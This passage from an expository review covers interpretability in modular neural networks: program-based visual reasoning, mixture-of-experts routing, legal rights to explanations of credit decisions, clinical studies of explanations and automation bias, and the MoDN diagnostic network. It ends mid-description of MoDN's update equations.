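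A rule learned from the training pictures determines whether the program's answer is accepted. If it is rejected, a general model answers instead, and the stored program no longer explains the answer. The program has to work on many pictures, so it is less likely to succeed by luck than a program that answers a single question. But programs are still selected for correct answers rather than correct intermediate values.

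Liu and colleagues also tested having a language model write the final answer after seeing the program's result. On 268 questions from the TIR-Bench benchmark, the model turned ten right results into wrong answers and corrected four wrong ones. VisualCoding avoids this loss by returning the program's result directly. This also matters for faithfulness, because a program is a poor explanation of an answer that another model can change.

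*Vis2State* (Jin, Liu and Qian, 2026) separates inspecting a picture from solving the problem. A vision-language model inspects the picture, using tools that can, for example, enlarge a region or measure colours, and writes down the relevant facts as a "state". It then writes a program that receives only this state, not the picture.

In one puzzle solved with Vis2State, a player has to push a box to a flag in as few pushes as possible. The state lists the box at position (2, 3), the flag at (3, 4), the player at (4, 4) and a wall at (1, 3). The program searches the legal moves and finds that four pushes are enough. When the same model answered without tools, it misplaced the flag, overlooked the wall and answered two. A person can compare the listed positions with the picture and check the search separately.

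Jin and colleagues tested whether the programs depend on the state. They used two benchmarks, AlgoPuzzleVQA, a set of puzzles that need search or calculation, and PuzzleVQA, a set of visual patterns. From each, they took 200 questions that the saved programs had answered correctly. They edited the states so that a different answer became right, but left the programs unchanged. The programs gave the new right answer in 98.0% of cases on AlgoPuzzleVQA and 93.5% on PuzzleVQA. When the edits should not have changed the answer, the programs still answered correctly in 100% of cases on AlgoPuzzleVQA and 98.5% on PuzzleVQA.

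The Stack-NMN study lacked this kind of intervention, which is strong evidence that the programs use the facts in the state. It doesn't test whether those facts match the picture. The model also submits the final answer itself after the program runs, so that answer could differ from the program's result, as in the test by Liu and colleagues.

Perception remains a weak point. Jin and colleagues took 1,709 questions that the model had answered incorrectly without tools and sorted them by type of mistake. Vis2State correctly answered 75.9% of the questions where the mistake was in search or calculation, but only 55.4% of those where it was in perception.

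### Accuracy compared with direct answers

The table compares systems that use programs with a model that answers directly. In each row, the system with programs also uses that model, sometimes alongside others:

| System | Test | Model | Direct answer (%) | With programs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisProg, 2022 | GQA (subset) | ViLT | 47.8 | 50.5 |
| ViperGPT, 2023 | GQA | BLIP-2 | 44.7 | 48.1 |
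| VisProg, as run by Wan and colleagues | GQA | InternVL1.5 | 63.2 | 56.3 |
| VisualCoding, 2026 | Average of four benchmarks | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.0 | 76.1 |
| Vis2State, 2026 | AlgoPuzzleVQA | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 82.3 | 97.8 |
| Vis2State, 2026 | VisuLogic | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 35.5 | 49.1 |

The early systems did slightly better than weak question-answering networks, but ViperGPT still scored far below the best model trained for GQA, which reached 72.1%. With a stronger network, using a program made the results worse. GQA consists of questions about everyday photographs, which a good network can often answer in one step, and each extra call adds a chance of error. The 2026 systems were tested mainly on puzzles, which often need exact measurement or a long search, and code is well suited to both.

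Some of the recent gains come from sources other than the readable programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 66.8% with tools but no stored programs. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reached 96.9% on AlgoPuzzleVQA and 43.1% on VisuLogic, a set of visual logic questions, when it could inspect pictures and run code without writing an explicit state. Requiring the state didn't reduce accuracy and added six points on VisuLogic, but it made the model write 1.7 to 2.8 times as much text.

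A strong model can sometimes do as well without a program. Vis2State scored 93.3% on PuzzleVQA, while Liu and colleagues measured 93.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro answering directly, though on a different selection of questions. The main comparisons also leave out newer and stronger models, so it is unclear whether programs have an advantage over the best current ones. The benchmarks consist of photographs and puzzles, so their accuracy figures and error rates may not hold for medical images.

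## Mixture-of-experts models: routing among modules nobody named

The vision models that VisProg and ViperGPT call had names and known functions before any program used them. Many large language models also contain modules, called experts, but training alone determines what each expert does, and the experts are identified only by number. These mixture-of-experts models choose which experts to run for each token (a word or piece of a word). Engineers adopted the design to save computation. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) cites figures of 2% to 15% for the share of parameters used on each input. Researchers still disagree about whether people can make sense of how these models choose experts.

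### One token, four experts

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer receives a vector *x* for every token. In an ordinary, or dense, model, the vector passes through the same feed-forward network whatever the token is. A sparse mixture-of-experts layer has many such networks. A small component called the router multiplies *x* by a trained matrix, which gives each expert a score. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities, the layer keeps the *k* experts with the highest ones, and their outputs *E*ᵢ(*x*) are added up with weights *g*ᵢ:

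y = Σᵢ gᵢ · Eᵢ(x), summed over the chosen experts

Some models first rescale the chosen experts' weights so that they sum to one. With four experts, *k* = 2 and invented numbers, the calculation looks like this:

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Router score | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Probability | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Weight after keeping the top two | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 | 0 |
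| Output | (2, 0) | (0, 3) | not run | not run |

The layer outputs 0.73 · (2, 0) + 0.27 · (0, 3) = (1.46, 0.81). The layout is hard in that experts 3 and 4 don't run, and soft in that the other two experts' outputs are blended.

Experts 3 and 4 also learn nothing from this token, which is how module collapse can begin. Most developers therefore add a load-balancing term to the training loss. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, give a standard version for *n* experts:

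L = n · Σᵢ fᵢPᵢ

Here *f*ᵢ is the fraction of tokens sent to expert *i*, and *P*ᵢ is the expert's average probability. If each of the four experts takes half the tokens and has an average probability of 0.25, the term is 2.0. If experts 1 and 2 take every token, with average probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, it rises to 3.6. Training then lowers the probabilities of the busy experts. Using the experts evenly also spreads the work across the chips that hold them. But the term does not depend on what the tokens mean, so purely random routing would satisfy it.

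### Why a list of experts is not yet an explanation

Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, has 48 layers with 128 experts each and runs eight experts per layer. The layout for one token is therefore a list of 384 expert numbers. The list records exactly which experts ran, but not what any of them did. Unlike the name "find" in the dog program, "expert 50" doesn't suggest a function that someone could test for.

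An expert's number corresponds to something consistent in its output. Bistras and Johnson (2026), in *The Router Already Knows*, trained a small dictionary of recurring patterns for each expert in one layer of Google's Gemma 4 26B-A4B. The dictionaries explained 51.8% of the variance in the experts' outputs, compared with 38.7% when the pairing of experts and dictionaries was reshuffled for every text. Part of the gain may come from the architecture, which confines each expert's output to at most a quarter of the available dimensions. Bistras and Johnson did not test whether people could interpret the patterns.

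The list of chosen experts also leaves out most of what the experts process. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (Ye, Yuan and Sharkey, 2026) splits each token's vector into a part that affects the router's scores and a part that can't. A router for 128 experts can respond to at most 128 independent directions in a vector that usually has thousands of entries. The chosen experts process both parts, so two tokens can have the same list of experts and very different outputs.

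Even so, Ye and colleagues found meaning in the sequence of experts across layers. They recorded the top expert in each layer for 500 colons passing through Qwen3-30B-A3B. Colons in Python type annotations, colons that introduce something and colons in clock times took visibly different paths. In OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, tokens that shared a path through nine middle layers often had related meanings in different languages. One path grouped "Adidas", "McDonald" and the Chinese name of the computer maker Lenovo. A reader can discover such a meaning only by collecting many tokens with the same path, because the list of experts alone doesn't reveal it.

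### What happens when modules and routing are learned together

In *Modular Networks*, Kirsch, Kunze and Barber (2018) trained modules and a router together without a load-balancing term. Their system stored the best choice of modules found so far for each training example. In their language experiments, it sampled ten alternatives at a time and switched if one did better. It then took 15 gradient steps, training the modules on the stored choices and the router to predict them. Kirsch and colleagues found that repeating the gradient steps was essential to avoid collapse.

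This worked perfectly on a toy problem. The data came from two clusters of points, one to be rotated and the other to be stretched. Each of the two modules learned one of these operations, and the router learned to send each point to the right module.

They also trained a small language model on 0.9 million words. With one module chosen from 15 at each step, it reached a perplexity of 229.7, where lower means better prediction of the next word. A version with one fixed module scored 247.4, and the same modular network trained by reinforcement learning scored 240.8. One module handled numerals, another the beginnings of sentences and another the word "the". Kirsch and colleagues showed examples for only a few of the 15 modules, so it isn't clear how many had roles that people could name.

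Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, used synthetic tasks in which the right division of labour was known. In the simplest, each example contains two numbers and a label for one of *R* rules, and each rule combines the numbers with different coefficients. The networks had *R* modules, so perfect specialisation meant one module per rule. If *p*(*m*) is the share of the work that goes to module *m*, one measure of collapse is

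C = 1 − R · minₘ p(m)

With four modules, *C* is 0 if all do equal work and 0.8 if the least-used one does 5% of the work. A separate measure compares the pattern of module use with the nearest one-to-one matching of modules to rules. Both measures are needed because random routing avoids collapse without any specialisation.

Mittal and colleagues trained about 20,000 models. Those whose routing was fixed to match the rules usually performed best. Models that learned their own routing only slightly outperformed undivided networks, and both collapse and poor specialisation got worse as the number of rules rose from 2 to 32. The problems persisted even when the router saw only the rule label. Dividing the work by rule would have improved performance, but training often failed to find that division. These networks blended all their modules and had no load-balancing term, so the result may not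 carry over directly to sparse language models.

### How RouterInterp describes an expert

Nobody has a list of the true rules for a language model. Earlier researchers counted which experts handled which kinds of text, and the developers of Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model, found no obvious pattern by topic. Lasy and colleagues repeated this count on gpt-oss-20b with 16 kinds of text, including code, law and medicine. They found that most experts received each kind roughly in proportion to how often it occurred.

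Their explanation is that an expert specialises in several narrow, unrelated topics at once. Topics that rarely occur together can share an expert with little interference. Load balancing may add to this, because when a training batch covers only a few subjects, spreading its tokens evenly forces those about the same subject onto different experts.

To find an expert's topics, RouterInterp uses a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild each vector from a few entries in a large dictionary of learned features. Many features respond to a recognisable pattern, such as names of medical conditions. The method first works out how far each active feature helps an expert get selected. It defines the expert's margin as

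mᵢ = hᵢ − τᵢ

where *h*ᵢ is the expert's router score and τᵢ is the *k*-th highest score among the other experts. A positive margin means that the expert runs. In the example above, expert 2 has a margin of 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5. A feature's contribution is its strength times the slope of the margin in that feature's direction, which estimates how much the margin would fall without it. If a feature contributes 0.6 to expert 2's margin, removing it should let expert 3 take expert 2's place.

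For each expert, RouterInterp keeps the 45 features whose contributions are most specific to that expert, and it assigns each feature to at most one expert. It then gives a language model, Claude Sonnet 5, passages where a feature is active and the expert was selected, along with passages where the same feature is active but the expert was not selected. The language model uses these contrasts to write a single description of the expert. For one randomly chosen expert, the description covers words for injuries such as "bruised", electronic components such as diodes, and the endings of brand names, among other things.

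### How well the descriptions predict routing

Lasy and colleagues gave each description to another language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, with 15 passages in which the expert had processed the highlighted tokens and 85 in which it had not run at all. The model had to tell them apart. The table gives average F1 scores, including those for descriptions made by the method of Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*:

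| Basis for the prediction | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE-1B-7B |
|---|---|---|
| RouterInterp descriptions | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Descriptions by the method of Herbst and colleagues | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Each expert's 100 most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Always answering "selected" | 0.26 | 0.26 |

RouterInterp did best in every layer tested, but its descriptions are still rough. On gpt-oss-20b, they matched 64% of the passages in which the expert ran, but the expert did not run in 53% of the passages they matched. Predicting which tokens go to an expert within a single passage would probably be harder, since the negative passages in this test never used the expert.

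A simple classifier that uses the features directly predicts routing better than descriptions of them do. Its F1 was 0.73 in one layer of gpt-oss-20b and 0.74 in one layer of OLMoE-1B-7B. The classifier had access to all the features and was evaluated on a different test, so the gap doesn't measure exactly how much putting the features into words hurts prediction.

In a small human evaluation, two people did the scoring model's task on 150 passages for 25 experts from one layer of gpt-oss-20b. They agreed with each other on 81% of passages and with the scoring model on 86%. Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.49 between the two people and 0.60 between the people and the scoring model. These results support using the model as a scorer, but they don't show that the descriptions are accurate or would help someone judge one of the language model's answers.

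High scores would show only that the descriptions are behaviourally faithful to the router, since they cover when an expert runs and not what it computes. RouterInterp also estimates the contributions of features from slopes, and doesn't confirm these estimates by removing features and rerunning the model.

### Do experts have one job or many?

Lasy and colleagues argue that experts cover unrelated topics. They sorted the features' meanings into about 50 clusters and found that an expert's 20 most predictive features fell into 11.3 clusters on average in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE-1B-7B. A single narrow topic would give one cluster, and random assignment would give about 16.6. However, a broad subject such as medicine could easily span several clusters, so the test is stronger evidence against narrow specialists than against broad ones.

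Herbst and colleagues conclude instead that experts perform narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. They described each expert from the 20 passages in which it changed the token's vector most. Most of the descriptions achieved an F1 above 0.8, but half of the test passages were positive, so always answering "yes" would have scored 0.67. The positive passages were also ones in which the expert was highly active, which favours descriptions of an expert's main task and hides its minor ones. In the more varied test by Lasy and colleagues, 19% of the descriptions made this way for OLMoE-1B-7B scored zero.

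Herbst and colleagues also wrote new sentences to test their descriptions. For an expert described as completing "the elephant in the" with "room", for example, they measured how much it raised the score of "room". In most cases the expert was the largest contributor in its layer or among the top eight. But OLMoE-1B-7B runs only eight experts per layer, so ranking in the top eight shows little more than that the expert was selected. They did not remove the expert to see whether the prediction changed.

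Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, measured what each expert contributes to a layer's output. Because the output is a weighted sum, a feature's strength in it is exactly the sum of one part per expert and a constant. In the four-expert example, a feature that depends only on the second number gets 0.81 from expert 2 and nothing from expert 1, although expert 1 has nearly three times expert 2's weight. In layer 30 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the highest-weighted expert had 23% of the weight on average, while the largest contributor to a feature supplied 51% of the positive contributions.

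Some experts in that layer have clear subjects. GPT-5.5 judged that 86.7% of the sampled features driven mainly by expert 50 were about Java programming, compared with 1.9% of those driven by other experts. Expert 57 covers front-end web code, and expert 1 covers geometry. However, Zhuo and colleagues report such percentages for only four experts, and expert 72 combines algorithms with exercise and health. Another 36 of the 128 experts deal mainly with things like punctuation, languages and names, and we would miss them if we counted experts only by subject.

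These findings may be compatible, because an expert can run on many kinds of token and still have most of its effect on one. The models also have different numbers of experts per layer (128 in Qwen3-30B-A3B, 64 in OLMoE-1B-7B and 32 in gpt-oss-20b), and with fewer experts, each must cover more topics. Testing both methods on the same layer would help to separate these explanations. Some experts may not specialise by subject. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) describes a "standing committee" of experts that rank among the most used in over 80% of the subject areas tested.

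### Training experts to be easier to name

Wang and colleagues changed the training so that experts would group by subject without anyone labeling the subjects. For each document, the router averages its probabilities over all tokens to pick a pool of experts, and every token must use experts from that pool. Balancing the load over only a few documents would work against this grouping by spreading each document across many experts, so they balanced it over many documents at once.

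They then tested the result by removing experts, which the studies of finished models above did not do. On exam questions grouped by subject, keeping only the most relevant quarter of the experts lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, compared with about ten for a standard model trained on the same data. Keeping an eighth lowered it by about three points, compared with 15. With all experts, the new model did slightly worse than the standard one on most tests, for example scoring 12.0% against 13.9% on school mathematics problems. The removals show that a group of experts is nearly sufficient for a subject, but not what each expert in the group does.

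Other attempts change the router or the training data. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) uses a router that favours experts with more interpretable activations. *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) obtained experts for recognisable kinds of word, but attributed this to the training recipe rather than its new routing method. In *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026), people choose domains such as mathematics or code, train one expert on each, and then combine the experts. Each expert has a name from the start, but the name describes its training data and may not describe everything it does in the combined model. Designers can also control experts' inputs, as InterpretCC does by tying experts to groups of features that people define.

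## A refused loan: what high-stakes decisions require of an explanation

Most of the networks described so far answered questions about pictures and text, where a wrong answer does little harm. In credit and medicine, an error harms a person, who often can't see how it arose. Suppose a bank uses a model with three modules, which award points for payment history, debt relative to income and the age of the applicant's accounts. The bank lends to applicants with at least 60 points. One applicant gets 22, 14 and 16 points, a total of 52, so the bank refuses the loan.

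The applicant needs to know whether the bank used correct data and what would have to change for the loan to be approved. The bank's staff need to know when to overrule the model. A court needs to know what the model did with this application, and needs evidence that the bank's account of it is true. A full printout of the model might satisfy the court's expert witness but be useless to the applicant.

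### What an applicant in the EU can demand

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on a similar case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), in February 2025. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit reference agency. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the judgment, reports that the customer's credit score was good, which made the refusal harder to understand.

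The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the person can understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because it is neither concise nor intelligible. The Court suggested telling people how far different data would have changed the result.

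The word "actually" matters here, because it in effect requires a faithful explanation and not just a convincing one.

In the example, the bank could tell the applicant that eight more points would have changed the decision, and that having less debt would have earned them. This is true only if the other points stay the same. If the applicant pays off a loan and closes the account, the average age of the remaining accounts may fall, and the new total may still be below 60. To give reliable advice, the bank has to run the whole model on the changed application.

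Companies often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. The Court ruled that they must then give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides. National law can't create a blanket exemption for trade secrets. In 2025 Hamburg's data protection commissioner fined a financial company €492,000 for failing to properly explain automated refusals of credit card applications.

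The GDPR's rules apply to decisions made solely by automated means, although the Court held in 2023 that a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily. *Article 86* of the EU AI Act, as published by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, also covers decisions a person makes based on a system's output. It lets the applicant ask the lender for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but only where other EU law doesn't already provide this right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, takes this to mean that the GDPR right comes first. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively, but the article doesn't specify how detailed they must be.

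It is also unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, the right to an explanation applies from 2 August 2026, the AI Act's general start date. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the EU kept that date when it amended the Act in July 2026. But the right applies only to "high-risk" systems, and the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that classify credit systems as high-risk to 2 December 2027. A lender could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until then. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the Act's list of high-risk uses, which already exists.

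The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems already in use before the new date, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030, but an old credit model that a private bank leaves unchanged may never come under the Act. For a loan refused in late 2026, the GDPR is therefore the safer basis for a complaint. A separate EU proposal would have weakened the GDPR's safeguard against automated decisions. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital-rights network EDRi, reports that member states removed this change from a draft compromise.

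### What the lender needs

Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act concern the lender, which the Act calls the deployer. The developer must make a high-risk system transparent enough for the lender to interpret its output and use it appropriately. According to *Article 13*, on the AI Act Service Desk, the system's instructions must state its purpose, its tested accuracy and the known circumstances that could reduce this accuracy. Where appropriate, they must also report performance for specific groups of people.

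*Article 14*, from the AI Act Service Desk, requires that the people who oversee a system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Both articles were due to apply to credit systems from August 2026, but the amendment delayed this to December 2027. For AI in products such as medical devices, the date is now August 2028.

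Neither article requires a model that is interpretable by design. The instructions must describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", so a developer could comply with an opaque model, good documentation and some post-hoc method. Still, a loan officer who is supposed to overrule the model needs to know more than its average accuracy. If the payment-history module gave 22 points because it mixed up the records of two people with the same name, the officer can spot the error only by seeing both the module's output and the underlying records.

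### Specific reasons in the United States

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles refused applicants to specific reasons. Regulation B, which implements it, doesn't let lenders simply state that someone failed to reach a qualifying score. The regulation's official commentary requires the reasons to describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and it advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. But a lender can give a reason such as "length of residence" without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant, so the US rules require less than the CJEU expects.

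The commentary accepts more than one way to pick the main reasons from a scoring system. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. The choice can change the answer, as these invented averages show:

| Factor | This applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
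|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 22 | 25 | 33 |
| Debt relative to income | 14 | 21 | 22 |
| Age of accounts | 16 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 52 | 61 | 75 |

Compared with people who just passed, the applicant did worst on debt, with a gap of seven points. Compared with all applicants, they did worst on payment history, with a gap of 11 points. Both reasons describe the same model accurately, so even a model that anyone can read on one page doesn't give a single "main reason" for a refusal until someone chooses whom to compare the applicant with. Shanklin and colleagues found a similar problem with measures of faithfulness.

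The problem is worse for an opaque network, because the effect of one factor may depend on all the others. The lender then has no fixed points to compare and needs a post-hoc method to estimate each factor's effect. Different methods can give the applicant different reasons, and some of those reasons may be wrong.

### When a doctor can check the basis of a recommendation

Under the US 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises clinicians doesn't count as a medical device and so avoids review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. Another is that the software doesn't analyse medical images or signals, so a network that reads X-rays counts as a device however good its explanations are.

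The FDA's guidance on these conditions, revised in January 2026, recommends giving clinicians a plain-language account of the software's logic, the data behind it, its validation results and the relevant facts about the patient. This doesn't require an exact trace of the computation, and a doctor who can check a recommendation against the patient's records and a published guideline may not need one. A layout would help if it let the doctor check each step in the same way, for example by showing that the software classified a child's breathing rate as fast when the records give a normal one.

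If software fails this condition, the FDA regulates it as a device rather than banning it, and the developer may then have to show that it is safe and effective.

### Simple models or interpretable networks

None of these laws settles which kind of model to use. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (Rudin, 2019) argues that post-hoc explanation is the wrong goal. An explanation that matched an opaque model on every input would be equivalent to the model, so a simpler one must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model for 90% of applicants, the other 10% get explanations that don't fit their decisions, and applicants can't tell which group they are in.

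Rudin argues that when the data consist of meaningful, well-organised features, as in a loan application, opaque models usually aren't accurate enough to justify these drawbacks. Many models often fit such data almost equally well, and a large set of good models probably includes a simple one. Rudin proposes that nobody should use an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable one exists. A milder version would require anyone selling an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable ones are on the same task.

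In 2018 FICO, a credit-scoring company, helped to organise a competition in which teams had to build an opaque model of loan repayment and explain it. *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?* (Rudin and Radin, 2019) describes how Rudin's team instead submitted a model that needed no separate explanation. The model grouped related features into small models, each of which produced a readable risk score, and combined the scores. It was about as accurate as the opaque alternatives. It is modular but has a fixed layout, so anyone who proposes a dynamic layout for credit has to show what the extra complexity adds.

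Swamy, Frej and Käser (2023), in *The future of human-centric eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) is not post-hoc explanations*, share Rudin's distrust of post-hoc methods but want to keep neural networks. They expect people to go on using large networks because the networks are capable and easy to use, so the practical question is how to make them interpretable. This argument is strongest for images, long texts and hospital records that change over time, where a short list of rules may miss the relevant patterns.

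They list five requirements for an explanation. It should arrive within seconds. It should accurately reflect the network's own decision process, or at least include its degree of certainty. It should enable someone to do something about the result. People outside computer science should be able to understand it, and it should be consistent across similar cases.

They argue that post-hoc methods often fail on all five. Some take tens of minutes to run, and most come with no measure of confidence. Some give very different explanations when run with another random seed. Research covering more than 50 methods found that they systematically disagree. Asking experts to choose between the methods doesn't help much, since experts tended to prefer explanations that agreed with what they already believed.

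These needs can conflict. "Your accounts are too new" may be accurate and easy to understand, but the applicant can't act on it today. Consistency is a particular problem for dynamic layouts. Suppose a router runs an employment module only when its score for that module is above 0.5. Two almost identical applicants with scores of 0.49 and 0.51 get different layouts and perhaps different reasons. Swamy and colleagues call their own routed design consistent because it activates the same modules for each case, but running the same application twice is a weaker test than comparing two similar applications. The list of five needs also omits a court's need for a record it can check months later.

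Swamy and colleagues describe Rudin's alternative as traditional models, but Rudin has also helped to develop neural networks that classify an image by comparing its parts with learned examples. The two positions are therefore closer than they look, and the remaining disagreement is about how much of the computation must be readable. Swamy and colleagues accept opaque modules, provided people know which features each one receives. If an opaque module receives income and job history, the applicant learns that these features mattered, but not whether the module penalised a gap in employment for parental leave, which a simple scorecard would show.

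### The case for testing instead of explaining

A third group thinks that both sides overrate explanation. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Patients benefited because the drug was effective, and a plausible theory about its mechanism could not have replaced evidence that it worked. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* that current methods are unreliable for explaining individual decisions. They recommend thorough validation on varied groups of patients as a more direct way to make models safe.

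This is a good reason to demand validation, but validation can miss errors that an explanation would expose. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes models that learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. The pattern was real, because hospitals gave these patients intensive care. A model that used it would score well on further records from the same hospitals, but it would be dangerous if doctors used it to decide whom to send home. The researchers noticed the pattern because one of their models was simple enough to read. A trial of the model in use might also have revealed the danger, but only by exposing patients to it.

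Lenders also rarely learn whether the people they refused would have repaid, so their validation data are weakest for the group most likely to ask for an explanation. And an applicant can't tell from a model's good average accuracy whether the bank used the wrong payment record. Validation therefore can't replace an explanation, and the applicant has a legal right to one even if the model is excellent.

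### Whether explanations help people catch errors

If staff are supposed to catch the model's mistakes, an explanation should make them better at it. Experiments have so far found little evidence that explanations do this, at least for the kinds tested.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised study of 457 hospital clinicians in the United States. Each clinician judged whether patients in nine written cases had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some cases came with predictions from an ordinary model, and others with predictions from models deliberately biased, for example, to overestimate pneumonia in patients aged 80 or more. Half of the clinicians also saw heat maps showing which parts of the chest X-ray the model had used. The biased models' heat maps often highlighted irrelevant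 areas, which could have warned the clinicians.

Without any model, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how far the predictions changed this:

| Predictions from | Without heat map (points) | With heat map (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered about two of the 11 points lost to the biased model. The 95% interval for this benefit ran from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so a moderate benefit or a small harm remains possible. Even with the heat maps, clinicians did much worse than with no model.

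Changing the type of explanation can make people more likely to follow correct advice without helping them reject wrong advice. In *Care to Explain?*, Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues (2024) had 220 physicians read chest X-rays with advice from a supposed AI system. Some physicians saw the suspicious region marked on the image, and others saw similar images from earlier patients. When the advice was correct, the first group was right 92.8% of the time and the second 85.3%. When it was wrong, the figures fell to 23.6% and 26.1%.

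The results of later studies are broadly similar. In *The Human Factor in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues asked clinicians to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Seeing a model's estimates reduced their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. Adding explanations reduced it to 14.3 days, but this further improvement was not statistically significant, and some clinicians did worse with explanations than without.

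Fluent written advice carries similar risks. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. This group's average diagnostic score was 73.3%, compared with 84.9% in the group that received sound advice, even though all the physicians had been trained to use AI critically. No group received the same errors without written reasons, so the study shows that people over-rely on such advice but not whether the reasons contributed.

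All of these studies used opaque models. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people do better with a model they can read in full, as Rudin recommends, in a series of experiments with 3,800 participants in total. People estimated apartment prices with the help of a simple formula that used either two or eight features. Some saw the formula and others saw only its predictions. Those who saw the two-feature formula were better at predicting its output. But for an unusual apartment, where the formula was badly wrong, people who could see how it worked were less likely to correct it. The researchers suspected that the extra detail distracted people from the apartment.

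This result is a warning for modular networks, because a layout also adds detail. But layouts may not have the same effect, because they show intermediate results that people can compare with the case, such as a box around the wrong object. Wu and colleagues' machine critic found program errors more often when its input included these results. The human study of Stack-NMN was inconclusive, so a separate experiment is needed to test whether loan officers or doctors would also find more errors.

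### Tests for a modular model

Before anyone relies on a modular model for decisions like these, it should pass the following tests:

1. It predicts better than a carefully built simple model, such as a scorecard, on data from a later period or another institution. If it doesn't, the simple model is the better choice.
2. Each module's output matches its name when people check it against known cases, including cases from small groups and rare conditions.
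3. Changing a module's output changes the decision as the layout implies. If the bank tells the applicant that a lower debt would have led to approval, running the model on the changed application gives an approval.
4. Features that the layout marks as unused have no effect on the decision by any other path.
5. Small, irrelevant changes to an application don't change the layout or the stated reasons, and neither does retraining from a different random starting point.
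6. The lender or hospital keeps the inputs, the layout, the module outputs and the exact version of the model, so that a court's expert can repeat the decision.
7. In a randomised trial that includes planted errors, staff who see the layout catch more wrong predictions than staff who see only the prediction, without rejecting more correct ones.

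## MoDN and FedMoDN: diagnosing sick children one question at a time

A clinician who examines a feverish child revises the likely diagnosis with each answer and measurement. *Modular Clinical Decision Support Networks (MoDN)* (Trottet, Vogels and colleagues, 2023) presents a neural network that updates its predictions in the same way. MoDN has one module for each question a clinician might ask and one for each diagnosis. A question's module runs only if the clinician has asked that question, so the sequence of questions is the layout. This layout is hard and dynamic. The rules of the clinic's questionnaire, not the network, determine which question follows which answer.

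### How an answer changes the prediction

MoDN represents a child by a list of numbers called the state. Each question has an encoder, a module that changes the state, and each diagnosis has a decoder, a module that turns the state into a probability. The starting state, *s*₀, is a list of trained numbers that is the same for every child. If *a*ₜ is the answer to the question asked at step *t*, then

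sₜ = Eₜ(sₜ₋₁, aₜ)

pₜ(d) = Dᵈ(sₜ)

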